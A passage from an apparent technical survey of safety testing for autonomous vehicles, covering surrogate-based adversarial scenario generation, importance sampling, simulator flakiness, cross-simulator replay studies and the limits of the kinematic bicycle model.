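so it prefers moves that are both common and dangerous. The tester doesn't know $Q$ for the real vehicle and has to use the surrogate's. If the surrogate never crashes after a certain move, the rule gives that move a probability of zero, even if the real vehicle would crash.

Later test platforms use the same approach. *TeraSim* (2025) raises the probability of dangerous interactions to reduce the distance the tested vehicle must drive. But the estimate can only be as accurate as the natural frequencies in $p$, which are hard to measure because recorded driving contains few crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) models the human errors that cause crashes and adjusts their probabilities until the simulated mix of crash types matches real statistics.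 It assumes that doubling the probability of an error doubles the number of crashes it causes.

### A surrogate that drives too carefully

Yang, Bai and colleagues simulated a test in which a car overtakes two vehicles. The rear vehicle may pull out to overtake as well, and the tested car may then run into it. The tested car follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for how drivers keep their distance. When the researchers built the adversary on a single, more conservative surrogate, the estimated crash rate never converged to the rate in natural traffic. They explain that the adversary probably left out scenes that were dangerous for the tested car but not for the surrogate.

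The made-up cut-in suggests that these omissions could be especially harmful. At the original speeds, its avoidable collisions all happen at gaps of about 21 to 24 metres. A surrogate that brakes like the model driver would avoid a collision at those gaps, so an adversary built on it would have no incentive to cut in there. A test of the slower policy would then count only crashes that the model driver would also have had.

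Wang and colleagues' replay results gave some support to building attacks against a robust policy. But a robust surrogate is riskier for estimating a crash rate, because a surrogate that crashes too rarely can make the estimate wrong, while crashing too often wastes tests on harmless scenes.

### Reweighting several surrogates

The remedy is to combine several surrogates that drive differently. Yang, Bai and colleagues used a normal, an aggressive and a conservative one. When they weighted the surrogates equally, the estimates converged to the natural crash rate for all three cars they tested.

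They then adjusted the weights to suit each car, using dense reinforcement learning, which other researchers have also tried with a real car on a test track. The method learns only from critical situations and skips the long uneventful stretches between them. Each run starts in a situation that at least one surrogate considers dangerous. The background vehicles favour moves for which the target's crash risk, as learned so far, differs most from the surrogates' combined prediction. They also favour moves that are common in real traffic or that they have rarely tried. After each run, the program updates its estimate $Q$ of the target's risk and chooses the weights $\alpha_j$ that minimise

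$$\sum_{(s,a)} \Big[\,Q(s,a) - \sum_j \alpha_j\,Q_j(s,a)\Big]^2$$

where $Q_j$ is the risk according to surrogate $j$. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. When they stop changing much, the program fixes them and starts the main test.

The table shows how many million tests it took to narrow the confidence interval to ±30% of the estimated crash rate.

| Tested car | Weights (normal, aggressive, conservative) | Natural traffic | Equal weights | Adjusted weights | Tests saved by adjusting |
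|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, identical to the normal surrogate | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 123 | 4.46 | 2.78 | 38% |
| IDM with other settings | 0.82, 0.16, 0.02 | 70.1 | 1.94 | 1.52 | 22% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 0.65, 0.02, 0.33 | 157 | 5.74 | 3.67 | 36% |

Finding the weights took another 35,000 to 49,000 tests per car. If the table's totals exclude these tests, the savings fall slightly, to 37%, 19% and 35%.

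The first car is an easy case because one of the surrogates matches it exactly. The third is more informative because it learned to drive by trial and error and no surrogate matches it. Even with equal weights, it needed 27 times fewer tests than in natural traffic. This speed-up, unlike an unbiased estimate alone, is evidence of transfer, because it means that scenes chosen for being dangerous to simple driving formulas were often dangerous to the learned policy too. The policies may not share a specific fault, though, since some overtaking scenes are probably hard for any driver.

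Reweighting can't restore scenes that all the surrogates miss. The proof that the method converges assumes that the surrogates together flag every situation critical for the target, and the learning rule excludes all other situations. Nobody can check this assumption in advance for an unknown vehicle. Even the smallest total in the table, 1.5 million tests, is far more than anyone could run on a track.

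The tester can also adjust the results after the test. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, draw scenes from a mixture of adversaries and subtract a correction from each result. The correction averages zero, so it introduces no bias, but it cancels some of the random variation. If adversary $j$ has weight $\alpha_j$ in the mixture and would give a single-test variance of $\sigma_j^2$ on its own, the best correction brings the variance after $n$ tests down to at most

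$$\min_j \frac{\sigma_j^2}{n\,\alpha_j}$$

With three equally weighted surrogates, the variance is at most three times that of the best surrogate alone, so one good surrogate is enough. With ten surrogates, ten seconds of driving would require about $10^{102}$ separate corrections, so the method applies them only at critical moments. In simulated overtaking, it reduced the number of tests by roughly another factor of ten.

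### Keeping some ordinary traffic in the test

A simple safeguard against missing scenes that cause failures is to draw some test scenes from ordinary traffic, because any failure that can occur there will eventually come up. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, draw each scene from ordinary traffic with a fixed probability ε. Otherwise, they choose a scene that a neural network predicts is likely to cause a failure. The network is first trained on a surrogate, then updated with the target's results as the test proceeds.

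The safeguard keeps the estimate unbiased, but it may take a long time to reveal the missing failure. In the two-scene example, suppose a fifth of the tests come from ordinary traffic and the rest all use scene A. Scene B then comes up at only a fifth of its natural rate, so reducing the standard error to 30% takes about 139,000 tests, 2.5 times as many as with ordinary traffic alone. A tester who can run only a small number of tests may never see the failure.

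Yang, Xu and colleagues tried their method on two simulated games and a two-legged walking robot, not on driving. The results for the robot show what happens without the safeguard:

| Share of ordinary scenes | Flagged scenes that were real failures | Real failures that the network flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning from the target | 17% | 41% |
| None, after 150,000 tests | 30% | 4% |
| 20%, after 150,000 tests | 35% | 27% |
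| 50%, after 150,000 tests | 23% | 45% |

Without ordinary scenes, the network's predictions became more accurate, but it missed nearly all the other failures. This change would have looked like an improvement to a tester who measured only the share of tests that ended in failure.

When fewer tests are possible, Yang, Xu and colleagues reweight three existing surrogates instead of retraining a network. After 10,000 tests, reweighting predicted failures better than retraining in all three environments. But one of the three surrogates came from the target itself, so the experiment mainly shows that the method can identify the right surrogate when it is among the options.

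Other researchers learn the surrogate from the tested system instead of choosing one beforehand. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) starts with random scenes, trains a network on the recorded paths and risk levels, and uses it to predict the risk of untested scenes. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) studies a car braking behind another. The original model assumes braking at 8 m/s², but the simulated car can brake at only 3 m/s², which leaves a narrow band of failures among the supposedly safe starting positions. A statistical model learns where this band lies and directs the sampling there. The error then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tests, rather than to its square root as with plain sampling. But this is a very simple case, with two cars modelled as points, and the band would be much harder to find in traffic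 with many vehicles.

### Estimating a crash rate from five to twenty tests

Even a few hundred tests may be too many to run on a track. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces random sampling with a small fixed set of scenes. Each scene in the set represents all the scenes that are more similar to it than to any other in the set, and its weight $w_i$ is their combined natural frequency. If the car crashes in a scene that represents 0.2% of cut-ins, the estimated crash rate rises by 0.2 percentage points.

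The program chooses the scenes to work well for several surrogates at once. With $C_m$ for the crashes of surrogate $m$ and $\mu_m$ for its known crash rate, it looks for the set of scenes that solves

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\; \max_m\; \Big|\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,C_m(x_i) - \mu_m\Big|$$

This minimizes the largest error across the surrogates. Most of the chosen scenes are ones where the surrogates disagree, because those scenes reveal which surrogate the target resembles.

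The first version measures similarity by distance and speed. The second, from *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024), uses a neural network that learns from the surrogates which scenes count as similar. Li, He and colleagues tested both versions on simulated cut-ins with four surrogates and three targets. The surrogates and targets all used the IDM formula, with different settings. The table gives the average error with ten tests, as a percentage of the target's true crash rate.

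| Crashes per 1,000 cut-ins | Evenly spread scenes | First few-shot method | Learned similarity | Learned similarity, error exceeded in 1% of repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 97% | 36% | 20% | 36% |
| 1.42 | 100% | 40% | 27% | 59% |
| 0.66 | 116% | 75% | 31% | 60% |

An average error of 20% to 31% is small for only ten tests, since ten cut-ins from natural traffic would nearly always produce no crash. However, the method no longer guarantees an unbiased estimate, because it relies on the surrogates to predict what happens in scenes between the ten tested.

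If the target's behaviour is an exact mixture of the surrogates', its error cannot exceed the largest error among the surrogates. For the best set of ten scenes, that limit was 0.149 crashes per 1,000 cut-ins, and all 1,000 artificial mixtures that Li, He and colleagues tried stayed within it. The three targets in the table were not exact mixtures. With the same settings, their average errors were 0.56, 0.39 and 0.21, or 1.4 to 3.8 times the limit. The comparison is rough because these averages cover many sets of scenes, not just the best one.

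Real cars are unlikely to be exact mixtures of the surrogates either. Suppose one surrogate crashes at gaps below 20 metres and another at gaps below 25. An equal mixture has a 50% chance of crashing at any gap between 20 and 25 metres. A real car that reacts consistently might always crash at gaps below 22 metres and never at larger ones. Since the limit failed for targets that used the same formula as the surrogates, there is little reason to trust it for a vehicle with unknown software.

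### Searching for failures in a different car

The two-scene example also shows that poor transfer can make a search for the worst cases miss a failure entirely, whereas it only slows the statistical test as long as $q$ covers B. If the target crashes only in B, an adversary that learned to crash the surrogate by producing A finds nothing, and the tester may conclude that the car is safe. The statistical test with $q(B)=0.001$ would still reach a 30% standard error after about 11,100 tests, a tenth of what ordinary traffic would require.

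Sun, Feng and colleagues (2021) tried such a search on two cars in *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*. They used reinforcement learning to train an adversary that controls whichever background vehicle is nearest to the tested car. The adversary earned 1 point for crashing into that car and lost 1 for crashing into other traffic. The surrogate, a rule-based car, crashed in about one in a million natural runs and in 28.6% of runs with the adversary. When they replaced the surrogate with a car trained by reinforcement learning, the crash rate was 10%.

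The adversary remained dangerous to the second car, but how much of its gain in crash rate carried over is unknown, because Sun and colleagues report neither the second car's crash rate in natural traffic nor the result of an adversary trained against it. The same four of five crash types occurred with both cars, and the same type was the most common. The cars could share a weakness, or the similarity could come from the adversary, which attacks both cars in the way it learned from the first.

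Importance sampling can't turn the 10% into a natural crash rate because the trained adversary always picks its highest-rated action, which leaves every other action with a probability of zero. The lower figure doesn't prove that the second car is safer either, because an adversary trained against that car might have found failures that this one misses.

Sun and colleagues also trained a version of the adversary that could choose only actions seen in recorded traffic. It caused mainly sudden cut-ins and collisions in which both cars moved into the same lane. They conclude that the rule-based car is poor at avoiding collisions from the side, especially while changing lanes. They report no results for this version with the second car, although its more realistic attacks would have better tested whether that car shares the weakness.

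A tester who can run the real vehicle often enough can avoid the surrogate and train a new adversary for each vehicle. *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Zhu, Sidhu and Redmill, 2024) did this for two simulated cars that differed only in the minimum gap they tried to keep, 10 or 20 metres. The adversary drove ahead of the car and was rewarded most when the car came within 25 centimetres of it, but was penalised if they touched. In three training runs per car, it consistently learned to brake harder in front of the car with the larger gap. None of the final adversaries caused a collision in 200 test runs. How hard the adversary can safely brake therefore serves as a measure of how safe the car is.

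Zhu and colleagues did not swap the adversaries between the cars. The adversary that brakes harder would probably collide with the car that keeps the smaller gap, while the gentler one would make the other car look safer than it is. Changing one setting produced a different adversary, so an adversary trained on a surrogate could easily test a real vehicle too harshly or too gently.

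## Running the same scenario in a second simulator

A tester can also keep the driving policy and change the simulator. If a crash found in one simulator disappears in another, it may have depended on how the first one models brakes, tyres or camera images. But it may also have happened by chance and not recur even in the first simulator. Any comparison therefore needs a control: the tester repeats runs in the same simulator and measures how often the verdict (the pass or fail result of one run) changes.

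### How often one simulator gives two verdicts

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured this with CARLA and another widely used simulator, BeamNG. They ran each randomly generated test ten times, with fixed random seeds and the simulators' settings for repeatable runs where these existed. In four of their five setups, the tested car crossed a junction among other vehicles, none of them adversarial. In the fifth, it followed an empty road. The table shows the percentage of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others, out of 1,000 tests per setup (100 for Transfuser).

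| Simulator and driving system | Staying in lane | Distance from vehicles | Distance from fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6.0 | 6.6 | 16.3 | 4.0 |
| CARLA, Pylot (modular stack) | 1.2 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |
| CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end) | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot | 66.9 | 74.4 | 32.8 | 22.7 |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot, empty road | 0.9 | – | – | – |

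Even the low rates matter, because failures are also rare. Over ten runs of each test, Pylot got too close to another vehicle at least once in 66 tests, but running each test once found only 19 of these failures. If the 66 include the 64 inconsistent tests in the table, as the matching counts for BeamNG suggest, only two tests failed in all ten runs.

Amini and colleagues did not trace the causes, but they suspect small timing differences between the simulator and the driving system, random noise that both simulators add to camera images, and variation in the other traffic. They watched recordings of 40 inconsistent tests. In 28 of them, the runs looked like normal driving that turned out differently, and only one showed something physically impossible, a street that vanished under the car. Throwing out the runs that look wrong would therefore leave most of the inconsistency in place.

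A newer study, *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025), found a similar problem after running 128 CARLA scenes ten times each with TransFuser++, an end-to-end policy. In 40 scenes (31%), the number of safety violations changed between runs. This measure is stricter than a changed verdict, since going from one collision to two also counts. At one junction, the tested car sometimes got through safely, sometimes got stuck, sometimes hit a red car and once hit both the red car and a motorcyclist. In the simpler MetaDrive simulator, 200 scenes with a different policy gave identical results every time, including the path of every vehicle. This shows that inconsistency is avoidable, at least in a simple simulator, but *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) still treats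 it as a significant problem for commonly used simulators.

Small physical differences can change a verdict. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that cars and pedestrians in repeated CARLA runs strayed up to 59 centimetres from their average path. The deviation stayed within 1 centimetre only when the computer ran at 75% of its capacity or less and the run ended at the first collision. In the made-up cut-in, the gaps that led to avoidable collisions spanned about 3 metres, so a deviation of 59 centimetres could move a scene out of that range.

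The rate at which repeated runs disagree also depends on the number of runs. If a scene fails with probability $p$ in each run, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, while ten runs include both a pass and a failure with probability $1-p^{10}-(1-p)^{10}$. For $p=0.1$, these are 18% and 65%. The ten-run rates in the table are therefore too high to be a control for a comparison that runs each scene once per simulator. The 5% and 6% that Li and colleagues measured are closer to a suitable control.

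The control can be exact. Let a scene fail with probability $p_A$ in simulator A and $p_B$ in simulator B. Write $D_{AB}$ for the chance that one run in each gives different verdicts, and $D_{AA}$ and $D_{BB}$ for the chance that two runs in the same simulator do. Then

$$D_{AB} - \frac{D_{AA}+D_{BB}}{2} = (p_A - p_B)^2$$

A scene that fails half the time in both simulators will produce different verdicts in half of all comparisons between them, even though changing simulators has no effect on its failure rate. Subtracting the average rate at which repeat runs in the same simulator disagree leaves only the disagreement caused by changing simulators.

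### What has to match

The tester also has to rule out a badly copied scene. The road needs the same lanes and curves in both simulators, and every road user needs the same starting position, heading and speed. Simulators use different coordinates and units, so matching these takes some work. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, spent a two-month research visit moving a single pedestrian scene and the system under test from PreScan to Pro-SiVIC, two commercial simulators. They removed buildings and shadows to make the scenes as similar as possible, but the pedestrian was still a man with swinging arms in PreScan and a woman running like a sprinter in Pro-SiVIC, and mountains hid the horizon in only one of them.

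Triggers and time steps are easier to overlook. Many scenes start a manoeuvre when the tested car comes within a set distance, but the simulator can only react at its next time step. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran CARLA in steps of 0.15 seconds. In the made-up cut-in, the cars close at 10 m/s, so a lane change that starts one such step late shortens the gap by 1.5 metres, the entire margin by which the model driver avoids the collision. Comparing the recorded paths from both simulators before the main test, as *SimFusion* did in a pilot study, can reveal such errors.

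Timing also affects the data that reach the driving system. Pro-SiVIC sent sensor data every 40 milliseconds, but the system being tested missed about a fifth of the messages. Borg and colleagues therefore ran every scene 20 times in Pro-SiVIC and used the most common measurements.

The comparison is meant to vary the sensor models and vehicle physics. A tester should give the cameras the same position and field of view, but can't remove every difference in how the simulators render a pedestrian or model a tyre. A policy that drives from camera images may fail in the second simulator just because the images look unfamiliar. Running it through ordinary scenes there first would show whether it can handle those images.

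A tester can copy another road user's stored path into the second simulator point by point, provided that the vehicle there can follow it. With a reactive adversary, however, a small difference early in the run can lead to a different attack. If the crash then disappears, the reason may be a weaker attack rather than better driving by the policy. The tester can separate these explanations by also replaying the adversary's original path in the second simulator.

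### Four possible outcomes

Once the scene matches, running it in both simulators has four possible outcomes.

| | Passes in simulator B | Fails in simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulator A | No failure found | Either A misses a real failure or B produces an artefact |
| Fails in simulator A | Either A produces an artefact or B misses a real failure | The failure doesn't depend on a quirk of only one simulator |

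The share of scenes in which two simulators give the same verdict is a poor summary of how well they match, because the shared verdicts can include many easy scenes and hardly any failures. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues compared simple simulators with detailed ones and found the same verdict in 78.5% of scenes for one driving stack and 62.3% for another, but failures occurred in both simulators in only 1.7% of all scenes.

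A more useful comparison is between the share of A's failures that recur in B and the share of A's passes that fail in B. If the two shares are equal, knowing that a scenario failed in A doesn't help predict whether it will fail in B. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of how simulation compares with physical tests, recommends publishing the counts for all four combinations of pass and fail, since a missed failure and a false alarm have different consequences. The same advice makes sense when comparing two simulators.

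### Pedestrian scenes in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC

Borg and colleagues published enough detail to fill in the table in both directions. They tested PeVi, a system that looks for pedestrians ahead and warns the driver. The attack used a genetic search rather than a learned agent to choose the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed. The search favoured scenes in which the two came close. Forty searches in each simulator produced 400 scenes, all of them close encounters, meaning the pedestrian came within 1 metre of the car or within 0.5 seconds of a collision. A close encounter counted as unsafe if PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian.

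The team then replayed each set of 400 scenes in the other simulator.

| Source of the scenes and original verdict | Scenes | Unsafe in the other simulator | Still close, but detected | No longer close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan, unsafe | 229 | 78 | 45 | 106 |
| PreScan, safe | 171 | 38 | 114 | 19 |
| Pro-SiVIC, unsafe | 236 | 212 | 0 | 24 |
| Pro-SiVIC, safe | 164 | 0 | 64 | 100 |

The results depended heavily on which simulator the scenes came from. Of the 236 unsafe scenes from Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90%) were also unsafe in PreScan, and none of the safe scenes became unsafe. When scenes from PreScan were run in Pro-SiVIC, only 34% of the unsafe ones stayed unsafe, while 22% of the safe ones became unsafe. A failure in PreScan was therefore a weak predictor of failure in Pro-SiVIC. The verdicts matched in 53% of the 400 scenes from PreScan, and about 47% would have matched by chance.

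Part of the disagreement evidently arises because the two simulators moved the car or the pedestrian differently. PeVi only gives a warning and never brakes, so it cannot change how close the car gets to the pedestrian. Yet 125 of the 400 PreScan scenes were no longer close encounters in Pro-SiVIC. Since 396 of the 400 had ended in a collision in PreScan, at least 121 must have changed from a collision to a miss of more than a metre. With a policy that brakes or steers, these differences in motion would also change how the tested car responds.

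Borg and colleagues attribute the rest to the pedestrian's movement, the ready-made sensor models in each simulator or the way PeVi itself works. But a simple difference between the sensor models doesn't fully explain the results. Detection changed in 83 of the 275 PreScan scenes that were still close in Pro-SiVIC, and in none of the 276 Pro-SiVIC scenes that were still close in PreScan. If one simulator's pedestrians were just harder to detect, the difference should appear in both directions, unless the two searches found very different kinds of scene. The 20 repeats in Pro-SiVIC may also have contributed to this imbalance, because they made its search less likely to keep a scene that had failed by chance. Borg and colleagues don't report how often PreScan's own detection results changed on a repeat, which would be the most useful control.

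The team also used decision trees to look for patterns in the unsafe scenes, and the patterns differed between the simulators. In PreScan, unsafe scenes were mainly linked to car speeds above 68 km/h, while in Pro-SiVIC they were linked to the pedestrian's direction and speed. An engineer with only one simulator might have tried to fix the wrong thing. In both simulators, however, every scene with the car at 72 km/h or more was unsafe, so of all the weaknesses in the study, this one is the least likely to be an artefact of either simulator.

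How closely the simulators agreed also depended on what was measured. The pedestrian's distance from PeVi's warning zone differed by less than a metre in nearly nine out of ten replayed scenes. The time to collision, which relies on the simulated sensors, differed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49% of the scenes moved to PreScan and about 30% of those moved to Pro-SiVIC. Borg and colleagues recommend searching with measures that depend less on sensor models. This would probably make simulators agree more often, but real cars also rely on sensors, and a search that ignores them could miss the failures they cause.

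### Searching in two simulators at once

Waiting until after the search to replay scenes in a second simulator wastes much of the search if most failures occur in only one simulator. An earlier method called digital siblings runs a separate search in each of two simulators, replays each set of tests in the other simulator and prioritizes tests whose results match. In its evaluation, the combined results predicted failures in a digital twin, a simulation meant to reproduce a particular physical car, better than either simulator did alone. But the quirks of each simulator still influence its search until the replay stage.

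Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, compared simulators during the search for scenarios instead of after it. Their method, MultiSim, varies only the shape of an empty road, so it provides no direct evidence about adversarial cars. The same kind of search could in principle choose a car's path instead.

MultiSim runs each candidate road $x$ in two simulators. Let $e_1(x)$ and $e_2(x)$ be the furthest that the tested car strays from the centre of its lane in each, and let $a(x)$ measure how different the road is from those already saved. The search tries to minimise four quantities together:

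$$\big(-e_1(x),\; -e_2(x),\; |e_1(x)-e_2(x)|,\; -a(x)\big)$$

The first two reward bad driving in each simulator, the third rewards similar results in both, and the last rewards variety. The third alone would not identify failures, because the difference is also zero when the car follows a road perfectly in both simulators. A road counts as a failure only if the car strays more than 2.2 metres from the centre in both.

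Sorokin and colleagues used three simulators, BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, to test three lane-keeping systems that drive from camera images. DAVE-2 is a convolutional network, ViT uses a transformer, and TCP combines images with a planned path. All three systems had been trained on driving in all three simulators, which makes unfamiliar images a less likely cause of failure. TCP had originally been trained in CARLA and failed consistently in the new simulators until the team retrained it.

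To check the failures, the team reran a sample of them five times in each simulator that the search hadn't used. A failure was confirmed only if the car failed every time.

| Search method | Simulators used in the search | Other simulators that had to confirm | Failures confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 1 | 2 | 47% |
| Digital siblings | 2 | 1 | 65% |
| MultiSim | 2 | 1 | 70% |

Comparing 47% with 70% overstates MultiSim's advantage, because failures from a single simulator had to pass two checks, while MultiSim's had to pass only one. If the two checks were independent and equally hard, a 47% chance of passing both would mean a 69% chance of passing each, almost the same as MultiSim's 70%. The checks are probably not independent, since a very sharp curve is hard in every simulator, so the true rate for a single check is likely to be below 69%. With one check each, MultiSim's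 advantage could be anywhere from about 1 to 23 points.

The number of confirmed failures per search is a fairer measure, because it counts a failure only if it occurs in all three simulators, whichever method found it. Searching in Udacity alone found about as many confirmed failures for DAVE-2 as the best MultiSim pair, but for TCP, searching in BeamNG and Udacity together found more than searching in any single simulator. Even where the numbers are similar, testers have fewer false alarms to check with MultiSim.

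### When Udacity confirms a failure

MultiSim's confirmation rate averaged 70% but varied widely with the pair of simulators used in the search and the driving policy. When the search used BeamNG and Donkey, Udacity confirmed 98.5% of the failures they agreed on for DAVE-2 and 98.1% for ViT, but only 26% for TCP. When the search used BeamNG and Udacity, the rate was 80% for TCP but only 55% for DAVE-2.

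Sorokin and colleagues suggest that BeamNG and Donkey expose control errors because they model vehicle physics differently, while BeamNG and Udacity expose perception errors because their images differ more. They did not test this explanation. They also noticed that the car could not steer as sharply in Udacity as in the other two simulators, which may have caused many failures that occurred only in Udacity.

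That could explain why Udacity seemed reliable for checking failures but introduced spurious ones when it was part of the search. A car that can't steer sharply will leave the lane on many difficult roads, however good the driving system is. A simulator with such a car will confirm most failures found elsewhere, including artefacts. Including it in the search filters out very little, because the car fails on nearly every road that causes a failure in the other simulator. With DAVE-2, BeamNG's failures were confirmed less often when the search used both simulators than when it used BeamNG alone, even though the failures from BeamNG alone had to pass two checks.

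The 98% figures may therefore partly reflect a test that is easy to fail. There is no control showing how often the car leaves the lane in Udacity on equally curved roads that it handles well in both BeamNG and Donkey. If it often does, failing in Udacity is weak confirmation of a failure found elsewhere. The 26% figure for TCP shows that not every road causes a failure in Udacity, but it doesn't show whether the test is too easy to fail for the other two systems.

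Some disagreements had more specific causes. In BeamNG, the car often drifted into the left lane near the end of the road after a sharp curve, which it didn't do in the other simulators. It may have drifted because the road simply stopped there. No real road ends like that, so this failure is almost certainly an artefact of the test.

Other disagreements came from borderline roads. Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a road's shape whether BeamNG and Donkey would disagree. For DAVE-2, it predicted disagreement on roads between the clearly easy and the clearly hard ones. Skipping such roads raised the share of confirmed failures for TCP from 26% to 44%, but lowered it for DAVE-2 from 98.5% to 92.9%. Skipping them could also weaken adversarial testing, because many of the scenes that best separate a slow policy from a careful one are probably borderline too.

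### Shared simplifications

A second simulator adds more information when its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose half the failures found in simulator A are real faults and half are artefacts, and simulator B reproduces 90% of the real ones. If B also reproduces 10% of the artefacts, a failure that occurs in both is real with probability $0.9/(0.9+0.1)$, or 90%. Now suppose half the artefacts come from a simplification that B shares, so they always recur. B then reproduces 55% of the artefacts, and the probability falls to $0.9/(0.9+0.55)$, or 62%.

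Simulators often share such simplifications. Udacity and Donkey, for instance, both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body. Two simulators can also share an error that comes from the scene. The rear-end crashes that Li and colleagues found with replayed traffic would probably occur in any simulator that replays the same recordings.

Shared simplifications can also hide real failures. If two simulators both used the stronger brakes in the made-up cut-in, a car that crashes with the weaker ones would pass in both. A tester who suspects the brakes should therefore choose a second simulator with an independently built brake and tyre model, even if its graphics are worse.

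Even perfect agreement between two simulators can be weak evidence of what will happen in physical tests. In an example from outside driving, *SimVerity* (2026) compared two simulators for checking AI agents before physical deployment. The simulators agreed on every case that both could assess, and both missed the same physical failures.

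## From simplified vehicle dynamics to detailed simulation

Training an adversary can take hundreds of thousands of simulation steps, so researchers usually use a fast, simple simulator. Such simulators give the driving policy the true positions of other road users and compute each vehicle's motion with a few equations. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *SceneFactory-3D* that two of them, Waymax and GPUDrive, do not model tyre forces or limits on grip. Results from such simulators may therefore depend on cars that brake and turn better than real ones.

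### The kinematic bicycle model

The usual equations are those of the kinematic bicycle model, with its single front and rear wheels. Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018), in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, write it as

$$\dot X = V\cos(\psi+\beta), \quad \dot Y = V\sin(\psi+\beta), \quad \dot\psi = \frac{V}{l_r}\sin\beta, \quad \dot V = u_1, \quad \dot\delta = u_2$$

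$$\text{with} \quad \beta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{l_r}{l_f+l_r}\tan\delta\right)$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ give the car's position, $\psi$ its heading, $V$ its speed and $\delta$ the angle of the front wheel. The distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles are $l_f$ and $l_r$, and $\beta$ is the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel. The control inputs are the acceleration $u_1$ and the steering rate $u_2$.

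A car that obeys these equations always goes where its wheels point. If its axles are 2.8 metres apart, with the centre of gravity halfway between them, turning the front wheel by 10 degrees makes the car follow a circle of radius 16 metres at any speed. This takes a lateral acceleration of 1.6 m/s² at 5 m/s, but 14 m/s² at 15 m/s, which is more than ordinary tyres can supply, so a real car would slide wide.

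Polack and colleagues compared the equations with a more detailed vehicle model and found them valid only while lateral acceleration stays below $0.5\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the road's friction coefficient and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². On a dry road with $\mu = 1$, the limit is 4.9 m/s², so at 15 m/s the equations are valid only for curves with a radius of at least 46 metres.

Besides tyre slip, the model leaves out load transfer and actuator delay. Load transfer is the shift of weight between wheels during braking and cornering, which changes each tyre's grip. Actuator delay is the time between a command and the response of the brakes or steering. A detailed simulator adds some or all of these effects. It often also gives the driving policy simulated camera images or laser scans instead of true positions, so the policy may detect a vehicle late or misestimate its speed.

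### How a brake delay turns a near miss into a crash

Suppose the tested car drives at 15 m/s and an adversary pulls out and stops across its lane. The policy commands a deceleration of 6 m/s² when the gap is 20 metres. In the simple simulator, the car needs $15^2/(2 \times 6) = 18.75$ metres to stop, and it halts 1.25 metres short of the adversary. In the detailed simulator, the brakes respond 0.3 seconds later. The car travels $0.3 \times 15 = 4.5$ metres before it starts to slow, so it needs 23.25 metres to stop and hits the adversary at 6.2 m/s.

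The delay changes the verdict only if the policy starts braking at a gap between 18.75 and 23.25 metres. Few encounters in ordinary traffic fall within this range. An adversarial search produces far more of them, because it rewards the adversary for getting close.

In this example, the simple simulator misses a failure because it makes the tested car more capable than a real one. It can also produce a false failure by letting the adversary perform manoeuvres that a real car could not. A tester therefore has to check separately whether the adversary can physically drive its path and whether the tested car still fails when it meets that path.

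Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, measured how much simplified physics overstates a car's performance. They simulated an automated race car's lap of the Monza circuit 30 times with each of several vehicle models, and compared the results with recordings of the real lap, which reached 267 km/h. Their most detailed model predicted the car's largest deviation from its planned path to within about 0.1 metres. Without load transfer, the error doubled to 0.2 metres. It was 0.3 to 0.4 metres with a bicycle model that included tyre forces, which is still more detailed than the kinematic one. All the models except one with deliberately reduced grip tended to predict that the car would keep closer to its path than it did.

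Most of these errors shrink when the car corners more gently, but the error from ignoring actuator delay does not, so it also matters in ordinary driving. Near the limit of grip, reducing tyre grip by 10% changed the results over 18 times as much as any of the simplifications. A detailed simulator with the wrong tyre settings may therefore be no better than a simple one. These effect sizes come from one very stiff race car with no traffic around it, though Sagmeister and colleagues expect similar trends in other vehicles.

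### Whether the adversary can drive its path

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* limits the adversary's acceleration or braking to 7 m/s², its lateral acceleration to 3 m/s² and its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to 12.65 m/s³. The next table shows how often each method's adversaries break at least one of these limits, and how many avoidable collisions remain once those scenes are removed. SafeSim steers a diffusion model towards collisions, and Bezier-CAT draws a smooth curve that intercepts the tested car. The simplified version of CARS predicts a single bell-shaped distribution of movements.

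| Method | Time steps that break a limit | Avoidable collisions | Left if no step may break a limit | Left if up to 10% of steps may |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARS | 0.04% | 362 | 352 | 362 |
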